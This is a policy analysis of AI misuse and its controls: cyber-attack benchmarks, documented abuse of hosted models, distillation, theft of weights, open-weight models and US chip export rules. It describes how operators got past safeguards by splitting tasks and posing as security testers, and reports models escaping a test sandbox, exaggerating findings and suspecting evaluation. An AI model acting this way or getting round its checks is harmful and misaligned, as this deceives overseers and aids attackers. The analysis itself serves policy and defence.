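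One of the tests was ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. A model has to turn each flaw into a working attack, and earns credit for the stages it reaches. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open-weight model at cyberattacks a month earlier. But Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable closed models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

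The agencies also used the simulated company network, which has about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in 10 attempts, while the two strongest closed models did so six and seven times.

Ten attempts are too few to establish a success rate, since one success in ten is compatible with a true rate of less than 1% or more than 40%. If the rate really is 10%, an attacker who could keep trying would need about 22 attempts for a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. At the NCSC's figure of £65 an attempt, that would cost around £1,400. Against a real company, however, the early failures might alert someone.

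UK AISI and CAISI switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, but an ordinary customer would face those safeguards. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so anyone who downloads it can expect much the same behaviour. For someone with an ordinary account on a closed model, Kimi K3's disadvantage may therefore be smaller than the difference in scores, or may even disappear.

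The closed models have since improved. By November 2026, Mythos 5.2 had scored close to the maximum on ExploitBench, according to thezvi. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published software flaws in a test by Anthropic. Anthropic still concluded that the model couldn't carry out a complete cyber operation without human involvement, which would include inventing new methods and keeping access as defenders respond.

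### Missing defenders and suspicious models

The simulated company had no security staff or defensive software, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. The designers had also made sure the goal could be reached. AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it and gives it initial access. This matters because many small organisations have poor security, but a well-run power company is a harder target.

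Tests can also underestimate what a model can do. AISI and CAISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, but a determined attacker could allow more, supply better tools or step in when the model got stuck. A newer problem is that recent models sometimes suspect they are being tested. Mythos 5.2 and its public version, Fable 5.2, voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes the two models' behaviour in real use harder to predict.

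Defenders can use the same models. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has used successive Claude models during 2026 to find flaws in its code. One of its engineers told Anthropic that the flaws left after each round were fewer and subtler. This is evidence against premise 2, that attack beats defence, at least where fixes reach users quickly.

### How the comparison fares for each weapon

None of these experiments shows that an AI model is an essential input to a weapon. Five people completed the central laboratory tasks with only the internet for help. At most, the experiments show that models can make some kinds of harmful work easier or faster, which is a weaker reason to control them like uranium.

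Among weapons of mass destruction, biological weapons best support the comparison. Lack of expertise has been a real obstacle to making them, models now outscore virologists on difficult written questions, and an attacker could succeed with very little starting material. The remaining doubt is how much models help with laboratory work. The best trial found at most a modest benefit, but it tested models that are now more than a year old.

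The case is weaker for chemical weapons. The ratings by Anthropic's three chemists ranged from no help to the help of a knowledgeable specialist, which is very little evidence to base a policy on. Aum had trained chemists and still struggled to produce sarin in quantity. A model might help with such problems, but an attacker would also need equipment and precursors, which governments can already control.

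Tests of cyberattacks provide the clearest evidence that a model can replace human skill, because the model carries out the attack itself. But breaking into a company's network does far less harm than killing thousands of people, so in that respect cyberattacks fit the comparison with weapons materials less well. The comparison is most plausible for attacks on industrial systems that take years to repair, though the public evidence on those attacks comes mainly from simulations without defenders.

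The comparison of AI chips and model weights to weapons materials has the least support for nuclear weapons, where the uranium analogy comes from, because a group with excellent advice from a model would still lack enriched uranium.

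## How malicious users obtain models

Someone who wants a capable model for a harmful purpose can open an account with its developer, train another model on its answers, steal its weights, or download weights that a developer has published. Developers see only what happens on their own servers, so misuse through accounts is the best documented and misuse of downloaded models the least. Most of the known culprits are criminals, Chinese companies or people who work for governments, and few are terrorists.

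### Accounts on hosted models

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into other organisations' networks. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

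The operators picked the targets and left most of the other work to copies of Claude. Their software split each attack into small technical jobs that looked harmless individually, and the operators told the model they worked for security firms testing a client's defences. Claude mapped networks, found weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it had copied. People approved the riskier stages. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours and its operator for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

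That figure measures labour more than skill. People had built the framework, chosen the victims and decided when to go further. A group able to do that could presumably have broken into many of the same networks without AI, only more slowly. Most of the group's tools were ordinary open-source software. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. Woodward and Rogoyski add that AI-run campaigns have so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords.

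Criminals have since adopted much the same method. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the cases from December 2025 to August 2026 that the company considered most notable, so they are not typical. Several involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and demands money not to publish it. One of them took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. At an energy company, intruders claimed they could remotely change the current in customers' electric-car chargers. Hendrycks and colleagues had imagined something similar with thermostats, though Anthropic does not report any attempt to disrupt the grid.

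Anthropic also reviewed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the high-risk users stood out by how well they organised AI agents to carry out an attack, and no longer by their technical skill.

The September report's closest example of a rogue actor is a weapons cell in northern Yemen, much of which the Houthi movement controls. The cell used several copies of Claude in place of software engineers, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. It was developing guidance software for a rocket and had plans for a ballistic missile with a range of more than 2,000 kilometres. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many requests but missed others, partly because the cell hid its purpose and spread the work over many sessions. The cell test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours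 asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the cell had already built a simulation toolkit that works offline without Claude.

This helped a dangerous group, but with a conventional weapon, and the cell already had hardware and expertise. The five biology cases in the same report involve deadlier material and less obviously dangerous people. All the users were working scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude, and the company does not claim they meant harm. One was planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals, and Anthropic's filters confined this researcher to its weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. Another user had the much stronger Opus 5 draft, in about an hour, a whole grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The filters allowed this work because its stated aim was to weaken a virus,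 although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one.

Chip controls would have made little difference to these people, because Claude runs on chips in American companies' data centres. Better protection of the weights wouldn't have stopped them either. Only AI security, meaning safeguards and customer checks, applied to them, and its record is mixed. The filters held back the bird flu researcher. None of the hacking, weapons or biology cases involved Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Those models have stricter safeguards, but they had also been available for less time.

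Customer checks were weak because many of the users were not customers. Resellers opened accounts under false names and sold access to others. One such service, used by dozens of life scientists, was running again within days of a ban, and its developer had programmed it to use a competitor's model for questions Claude would refuse. The ShinyHunters affiliates used an access key they had stolen in a break-in to run attacks for about three weeks. Checking the key's rightful owner would have revealed nothing wrong. Anthropic now thinks the only safe way to offer the most advanced help with biology is through programmes for trusted users, which is close to what Hendrycks and colleagues proposed.

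### Distillation

Distillation copies some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. A developer collects answers from a strong model, the teacher, and trains its own model, the student, to give similar ones. If the teacher also writes out its reasoning, the student can learn the steps as well as the result. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about secretly distilling a competitor's model in violation of the competitor's terms of service.

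Training a small model to imitate a larger one is cheap. In 2023, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 turning a small Meta model into a passable chatbot, Alpaca, by training it on 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) found that models trained this way copied the original model's style much better than its knowledge. A terrorist group could afford to make a model like Alpaca, but it would not have a virologist's knowledge.

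The campaigns that American companies reported in 2026 were mostly much larger, and the biggest involved nearly 3,000 times as many exchanges as Alpaca had examples. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI told a committee of the House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways round its access restrictions to collect answers, according to Just Security. Anthropic's September report has higher counts and more companies:

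| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers as if their own models had written them, and kept exchanges for training.

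The argument became diplomatic in July, when Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3 (NDTV, *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*). In September, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory against several Chinese companies. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

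*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports a Moonshot employee's sarcastic reply that, since Fable became public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. The article also includes the objection that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Fable had been available briefly in June before Anthropic withdrew it, but that left little time to build a model around its answers, though a developer could have used them in the last stages of training. Anthropic says Moonshot drew mostly on Opus, a weaker line of models that had been on sale for longer. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the American agencies listed Fable as one of 18 models that Moonshot had distilled.

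China's Foreign Ministry called the American claims unfounded. The Commerce Ministry said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Chinese documents leave little doubt that Chinese developers distill American models. Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures and official papers, and found that the practice had spread from university research into industry (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, The Straits Times). It is much less clear how much distillation contributed to any particular Chinese model. Moonshot credits K3's gains to changes in the model's architecture.

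Distillation still requires chips, since the developer must train the student model. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, expects anti-distillation measures to affect some Chinese companies sooner than limits on computing power, because they disrupt the later stages of training that produce interim releases. He expects limits on computing power to have a major effect on the big initial training runs behind flagship models. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls because it still depends on chips. Anthropic competes with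 these companies and has long supported the controls, so its view is hardly neutral, but the technical point is sound.

Distillation mainly affects China's position relative to the United States, but it also matters for rogue actors when the student's developer publishes the weights, as Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu have done with major models. A terrorist who could never have run a campaign of 151 million exchanges may be able to download the resulting model. The teacher's safeguards do not carry over to that model, and Anthropic found in its own experiments that distilling a frontier model's general reasoning can help a student acquire dangerous abilities in biology and hacking, even if the exchanges contain little about either.

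The best defence is on the developer's servers. Zhipu tried to extract Fable's hacking abilities but got poor results because of the model's safeguards. It then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, which Zhipu's staff thought had weaker safeguards. This defence therefore depends on the least careful of the leading developers.

### Theft of weights

The standard reference on theft is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report for the research organisation RAND by Sella Nevo and colleagues. They identified 38 ways to attack a developer and defined five security levels. Each level should probably stop a certain class of attacker:

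| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's hackers on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
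| 5 | The most capable states on a top priority | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

Nevo and colleagues put well-resourced terrorist organisations in the same class as criminal syndicates, so the terrorist-proof security that Hendrycks and colleagues want is roughly level 3. Stopping North Korea probably requires level 4. Its hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, according to the FBI.

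The lower levels mostly require ordinary good security practice. To reach level 3, a developer keeps the weights on a few closely watched systems, reduces the number of people who can access them and prepares for a dishonest employee. Large files are also harder to steal. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1,400 gigabytes at 4 bits each. If a developer's systems block unexplained outgoing traffic above 10 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 140 days to copy a file of that size over the network, and might well be caught in that time. The highest level requires near-total isolation, and Nevo and colleagues thought that no company could reach it without years of work and help from national security agencies.

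Developers publish few details of their defences, so outsiders can't say with much confidence which level any of them has reached in 2026. Their stated aims are a partial guide. In May 2025, Anthropic adopted a standard meant to protect weights from criminals and most other non-state attackers, but not from sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target the company. Google DeepMind's safety framework of the same year recommended only about level 2 for a model that could significantly help unskilled people cause mass casualties, because it judged that attackers with few resources were unlikely to steal the weights. RAND places a well-resourced terrorist group above that level.

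OpenAI disclosed an accident in July 2026 in which several of its models, running with reduced safeguards in a test environment it believed was isolated, obtained credentials, found a previously unknown software flaw and reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who switched off the safeguards without properly sealing the environment. The accident was not a theft of weights, but it showed that OpenAI had been wrong about which of its systems could reach the outside world, which is the kind of mistake a thief would look for.

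The best-known leaks of model weights were breaches of trust by people outside the developer, not hacks. In February 2023, Meta shared its first LLaMA models with approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted the weights on a public forum. Meta sent takedown notices, but the copies kept circulating. In January 2024, an employee at a customer of the French company Mistral leaked a model that Mistral had supplied for early access. Vetting the developers' own staff would not have covered either leaker.

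Well-documented thefts of frontier weights by outsiders are harder to find. In 2024, American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI secrets for two Chinese companies (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026), but the files in that case described Google's data-centre technology, not a model's weights. The shortage of cases may mean that the defences work, that victims don't notice or don't report thefts, or that thieves see little point in stealing what they can rent, or download a few months later.

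### The lag of open-weight models

Downloading an openly released model is the simplest route for a rogue actor, as long as the published models are good enough. According to NDTV, the UK AI Security Institute found in 2026 that leading Chinese open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the institute had put the lag at six to ten months. Sebastian Raschka notes in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index in early December.

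The lag varies by skill, which a single figure doesn't show. In the joint British and American test, for instance, Kimi K3 was well behind the best closed models at building attacks on browser software. Safeguards also differ between models. In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

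The lag between closed and open-weight models is the time everyone else has to prepare. Suppose that in January a closed model becomes able to guide a novice through making a virus. If the recent pattern holds, an open-weight model will be able to do the same between May and August. The first Covid-19 vaccines, the fastest ever developed, took about 11 months, and power companies often take longer than that to replace vulnerable software. A lag of four to seven months is useful for fixing web browsers but too short for most other preparations.

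It may also be too late to apply the proposed ban on virologist-level weights as written. In 2025, a hosted model outscored 94% of expert virologists on a written test. If biology follows the general pattern, open-weight models reached that score in 2026 or earlier. A ban could still cover models that do better in the laboratory, where the evidence of danger is weaker so far.

Nobody knows how much harm people already do with downloaded models. A developer's threat report can't cover this use, because the requests never reach the developer's servers. Cases involving hosted models give a few hints. For example, a Chinese defence researcher who used Claude to write software for suppressing air defences also ran another model on an internal network, which Anthropic could not have switched off. When a developer closes such a user's account, the user loses only the advantage the hosted model has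 over the one they keep.

A developer that discovers a danger in a model after publishing its weights can release a safer version but can't make anyone switch to it. Copies of the original stay on private drives and file-sharing networks, and other people's altered versions spread under new names. A law can keep respectable websites from hosting the weights, but this would inconvenience ordinary users more than a determined group.

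### The case for open release

Defenders of open release mostly accept that misuse happens, but they ask how much of it is due to open weights. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) proposes a test of "marginal risk", the danger an open model adds to what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. An analyst should name a specific threat, establish how serious it was before open models, account for existing defences, and only then look for evidence that open weights make the threat worse. Many of the studies reviewed in the paper skipped some of these steps.

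Mail filters and browsers stop many phishing emails, whether a person or a model wrote them. In biology, the one large laboratory trial tested closed models with their biology filters off and found no clear benefit over using the internet alone. On that evidence, publishing the weights of a mid-2025 model added little risk.

Its weakness is that the baseline rises as new models are released. Kimi K3 beat the best earlier open model by only 8 points on the test of browser attacks, and the next release will be compared with K3. Each developer can truthfully say it added only a little to what was already available, even if open models become very dangerous after ten such steps. A fixed limit on ability, which Hendrycks and colleagues want, avoids this problem, but someone has to choose the limit in advance.

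Open weights also let outside researchers examine a model's inner workings, repeat one another's experiments and test safeguards without the developer's permission. Users of a hosted model have to trust the company's account of it, and the company can change the model at any time. Defenders of small networks can also run an open model on their own machines without sending confidential code to anyone.

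Independence became a more pressing argument for open-weight models in June 2026, when an American licensing order led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models worldwide and customers in allied countries lost access without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller countries keep open-weight models as a hedge against such decisions. Nobody can take back weights once they are published, which is why the hedge works and is also the main objection to publishing them. These benefits matter most for the great majority of models, which the proposed ban would not cover.

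### Removing dangerous material from training data

Some developers compromise by publishing a model's weights but filtering text on the most dangerous subjects out of its training data before training begins. This leaves much less dangerous knowledge in the weights than training the model to refuse, which leaves the knowledge where a little fine-tuning can uncover it.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models of about 7 billion weights with and without text relevant to biological weapons. The filtered models knew much less about the subject and did as well on others. They also resisted up to 300 million tokens of further training meant to teach it to them, far more than earlier safeguards had withstood. That much training takes only about 1.2 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations (six per weight per token), or roughly nine hours on one H100 at the speed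 assumed for the 758-chip example. A group would probably find it harder to collect the text than to do the training.

Moonshot tried filtering on a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by removing material on cyberattacks from its training data. It released the model in October 2026 and published the weights in November. The filtering cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so the filtering removed about a sixth of the improvement, and the published model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

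Hacking is probably hard to filter out because it depends heavily on general skill at reading and writing code. A developer that deleted everything useful to a hacker would have a model that couldn't program. This fits Anthropic's finding that a student model can pick up dangerous abilities from general reasoning alone. Work with pathogens depends more on particular facts, such as which strain to use or why a culture died, and a developer can delete those without making the model much less useful to most customers.

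Users can also easily restore the facts that filtering removes. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt, so filtering would do little to hinder an expert who has the right papers. It might hinder a novice more, because a model that wasn't trained on those papers would be less help in finding them.

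## US chip export rules from 2022 to November 2026

Governments have gone further with controls on chips than with the other controls Hendrycks and colleagues want, and most of the relevant law is American. The US policy was first directed against China's armed forces and chip industry. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* traces it to 2018, when the US government started tightening controls on advanced chips to limit what China could buy and make.

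### The China rules of 2022 and 2023

BIS first imposed controls specifically on AI chips in October 2022. Exporters now needed a licence to send China powerful chips, or a wider range of goods if they were for use in a supercomputer. BIS justified the rules by citing China's strategy of "military-civil fusion", under which civilian research also serves the armed forces. A machine counted as a supercomputer only if it could perform at least 100 quadrillion high-precision operations per second, so BIS was already targeting very large installations.

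The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it was both powerful and quick at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which did AI calculations about as fast as the A100 and H100 but had slower connections. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and used performance density instead, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains. BIS also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries, because Chinese buyers had been getting chips through intermediaries.

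The 2023 rule also based the licence requirement on where a company is headquartered. An exporter needs a licence to sell H100s to a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Ireland, for example, just as it does to sell them to the parent in Shenzhen. BIS repeated this in guidance in May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, after some companies had apparently assumed that the requirement had lapsed. BIS said the 2023 changes were meant to keep China from modernising its military in ways that threaten the United States and its allies, so any effect on terrorists would have been incidental.

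### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in its last full week in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to the whole world. No other American rule has come as close to treating chips the way nuclear exporters treat enrichment equipment, with conditions on nearly every buyer and easier terms for trusted ones. (It also put the weights of some closed models under control.)

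The rule sorted countries into tiers. Eighteen close allies, including Britain and Japan, could buy almost freely, while the arms-embargoed countries still could not buy. Most other countries had quotas. TechRepublic's *US Chip Export Rule Proposes Limits to Thwart Chinese GPUs* puts the basic limit at the equivalent of 50,000 advanced GPUs per country, which a government could double by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls and security. A company meeting certain security requirements could separately buy up to 320,000 over two years.

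BIS said it wanted to keep advanced models away from "malicious actors", which would certainly include terrorists. But the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described the threat as "countries of concern" getting advanced systems and the computing power to train them. The quotas fit the White House's description better, and so does an exemption for small orders. It let a customer outside the embargoed countries receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). That is about 1,700 H100s or H200s, and that many H200s could run 106 copies of Moonshot's Kimi K3 at sixteen per copy.

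Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reports that the Commerce Department said the requirements would have stifled innovation. The department also promised a replacement. Hendrycks and colleagues had published their strategy that March, when the worldwide chip licensing rule was still in place. The older controls on China stayed in force.

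### The weapons guidance of May 2025

BIS published guidance along with the announcement, and part of it concerned weapons of mass destruction. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* summarises how it works. If an American company sells servers to a data centre in Malaysia that rents them to a Chinese firm for training an AI model, the sale now carries a "red flag", a warning sign that the exporter has to resolve before going ahead. The red flag is that the model might be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. An exporter that ignores it may have broken the law if the model turns out to have such a use.

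The policy also covers Americans who support the training, even through a rented service, according to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule*. "Self-blinding", or deliberately not finding out, is no defence. A foreign company that trains such a model for a customer in an embargoed country could be added to the Entity List, BIS's list of restricted foreign parties.

This guidance is closer to the strategy's reasoning than any earlier chip rule, because its concern is what someone might do with a model. But it applies only to training for organisations based in China or another embargoed country, so it doesn't cover a group that downloads a finished model and runs it. According to National Law Review, the guidance also told exporters to look harder at data centres above 10 megawatts. A site of that size could power up to 8,000 H200s, at about 10 kilowatts per eight-chip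 server.

### H200s for China

President Trump announced in December 2025 that American companies could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with the US government taking a 25% fee. BIS put this into effect in January 2026 by reviewing licence applications case by case instead of presuming denial. The new policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The bandwidth limit partly makes up for the fact that TPP doesn't account for memory. The H200 is well inside both limits. The MI325X, a rival chip from the American company AMD, has a TPP of 20,919, so the TPP limit appears to have been set to include it. Nvidia's newer B200, at 36,000, is far above that limit.

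A seller has to meet several conditions. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and the sale must not reduce the supply to American customers. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers receive (Federal Register, 2026). If Nvidia sold a million H200s to American customers, it could apply to send up to 500,000 to China.

The policy seems to conflict with the comparison to weapons materials, because nuclear suppliers do not sell enriched uranium to a rival in return for a commission. The conflict is smaller if the danger is terrorism, because China already has advanced AI and its own reasons to keep it from terrorists. The Chinese buyer must also screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised people from using the chips remotely, which resembles what Hendrycks and colleagues hope great powers will do. It is unclear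 whether American officials could check this inside a Chinese data centre.

### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could still rent chips newer than the H200 from data centres in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand had become some of the largest importers of America's best AI chips, partly to serve such customers. On 16 November 2026 BIS released the rule on remote access, which took effect three days later. It is an "interim final rule", meaning it applies while BIS collects comments, and BIS may still revise it.

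BIS gave broader reasons than it had in 2022. According to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the agency was concerned that advanced computing could speed up the development of weapons of mass destruction, aid sophisticated cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and upset the global military balance. Hendrycks and colleagues make much the same case about the first two concerns. The rule's controls, though, depend on where a customer is headquartered and how much computing power it gets.

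Anyone who sends advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States now needs a licence if they know that the data centre gives, or will give, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. Subsidiaries count if their ultimate parent has its headquarters there. The threshold is equivalent to 758 H100s or H200s (in practice, 95 servers of eight chips each), or 334 of the faster B200s.

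An operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting the chips between two buildings if a network lets them work as a single system. Renting to a company in a third country that trains models for a Chinese company doesn't avoid it either. Computing used only to recommend products or content, as shopping sites and social media do, is exempt if the exporter reports it to BIS.

The rule can cover chips that are already installed. If a data centre in Norway buys 1,000 H200s for local customers and then rents them to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs its permission. The operator needs this permission even if it had no part in the original import. BIS will review applications case by case, which is milder than the presumption of denial for selling the newest chips directly to China.

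**Customer checks.** Chip sellers must now get information from a data centre about how it screens its customers, including whether anyone in Macau or an embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses or can't answer, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead. Most export controls punish sellers who go ahead despite knowing of a forbidden use, but this rule also puts sellers at risk if they don't find out.

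**Existing contracts.** A data centre that already provided this much computing power to such companies has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) points out that the rule leaves open what happens if an operator applies in time but BIS has not decided by that date.

**New destinations.** BIS also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries for which exporters need a licence whoever the customer is, bringing the total to about 45. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these five unusually high. Sales there to companies headquartered in the US are an exception and don't need a licence, but the suppliers must send BIS monthly reports naming the parties, the product, the quantity, its TPP and the date. These reports are the closest thing in the rules to the chip register that Hendrycks and colleagues propose,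 though they cover only American companies in five countries.

In July 2026 BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) announced that the United Arab Emirates would move into a group of favoured trading partners, citing the country's military partnership with the United States and its promises to prevent diversion and invest in American data centres. AI chip exports to other members of that group mostly need no licence. Exports to the UAE still need one in most cases, but BIS presumes that it will approve the application. They don't need one if the recipient and every end user are on a list of approved organisations, which includes the UAE government and certain companies. The data-centre control still applies, so an approved Emirati company can't use this status to rent 758 H100s to a Chinese developer without permission.

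**Chips that Chinese companies design.** A Chinese firm could design an AI chip and have a foreign factory make it. BIS already presumed that advanced chips from such factories were AI chips that needed a licence, unless the manufacturer could show otherwise. The new rule gives the manufacturer fewer ways to show that. It also requires licences worldwide for certain chips from designers that lack approved or authorised status. Holland & Knight says the rule immediately disrupts some Israeli designers too.

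The rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its tiers and its exemption for small orders. National Law Review observes that the new threshold is less than half the old exemption, but the two limit different things. The exemption limited what almost any customer in the world could buy in a year without a licence, while the new threshold limits what a data centre can rent to companies from about two dozen countries.

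### Doubts about BIS's authority, and two bills

BIS said in 2009 and again in 2014 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS now says that one kind of rental has needed a licence since 2023. If a Chinese company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power, BIS considers the chips to have been sent there "for" that company, and so already covered by the 2023 rule. It has told companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. National Law Review is sarcastic about BIS's claim, and companies that relied on the earlier advice have reason to be annoyed.

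WilmerHale doubts that existing law gives BIS the power to impose every part of the rule. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to chips rented through the cloud, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. Li reports in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* that the House of Representatives passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in January 2026. It had not become law when BIS issued the rule. If it isn't law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

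The Chip Security Act would require location checks on exported AI chips, a step toward the proposal for chips that report their own location. The SIA (2026), the trade association of American chipmakers, opposed the bill in March, calling the mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The November rule relies on records, customer checks and reports instead of location checks.

### Whom the rules would stop

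The main provisions differ a good deal in which adversary they would hinder:

| Provision | Terrorist group | Small pariah state | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences for direct sales to embargoed countries | Only if it buys there | Yes, on top of older sanctions | Yes, but easier terms for H200-class chips |
| 12 million TPP threshold for rented chips | No | Hinders training more than running models | Yes |
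| Checks on who owns a data centre's customers | Only if the owners are in an embargoed country | May expose front companies | Yes |
| Licences for Malaysia, Brazil and three other countries | Only if it buys there | Makes diversion harder | Yes |
| Limits on foreign factories | No | No, unless it can design advanced chips | Yes |

Aum Shinrikyo owned many businesses in Japan, including computer shops. If a similar group wanted two servers of H200s today to run a downloaded model, none of the chip rules would require a licence to export them to Japan. The Diffusion Rule would hardly have hindered the group either, because Japan was in the rule's top tier. Older provisions of the export regulations prohibit supplying designated terrorists or anyone the seller knows is making weapons of mass destruction. But the United States designated Aum a terrorist organisation only in 1997, two years after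 the subway attack, so a seller who checked the lists before then would not have found it.

North Korea is easier to name in a regulation. Like Iran and Syria, it is under an arms embargo, and companies can't lawfully sell it advanced chips without a licence. BIS would review any application with a presumption of denial. North Korea would have to work through front companies, and the new ownership checks might catch some of them, even those that rent fewer than 758 chips. The 758-chip threshold is less useful because BIS adds up only linked data centres, and copies of a finished model don't need to be linked. A front company could rent 700 H200s from each of three unconnected data centres without reaching the threshold. At sixteen chips a copy, each data centre could run 43 copies of Kimi K3.

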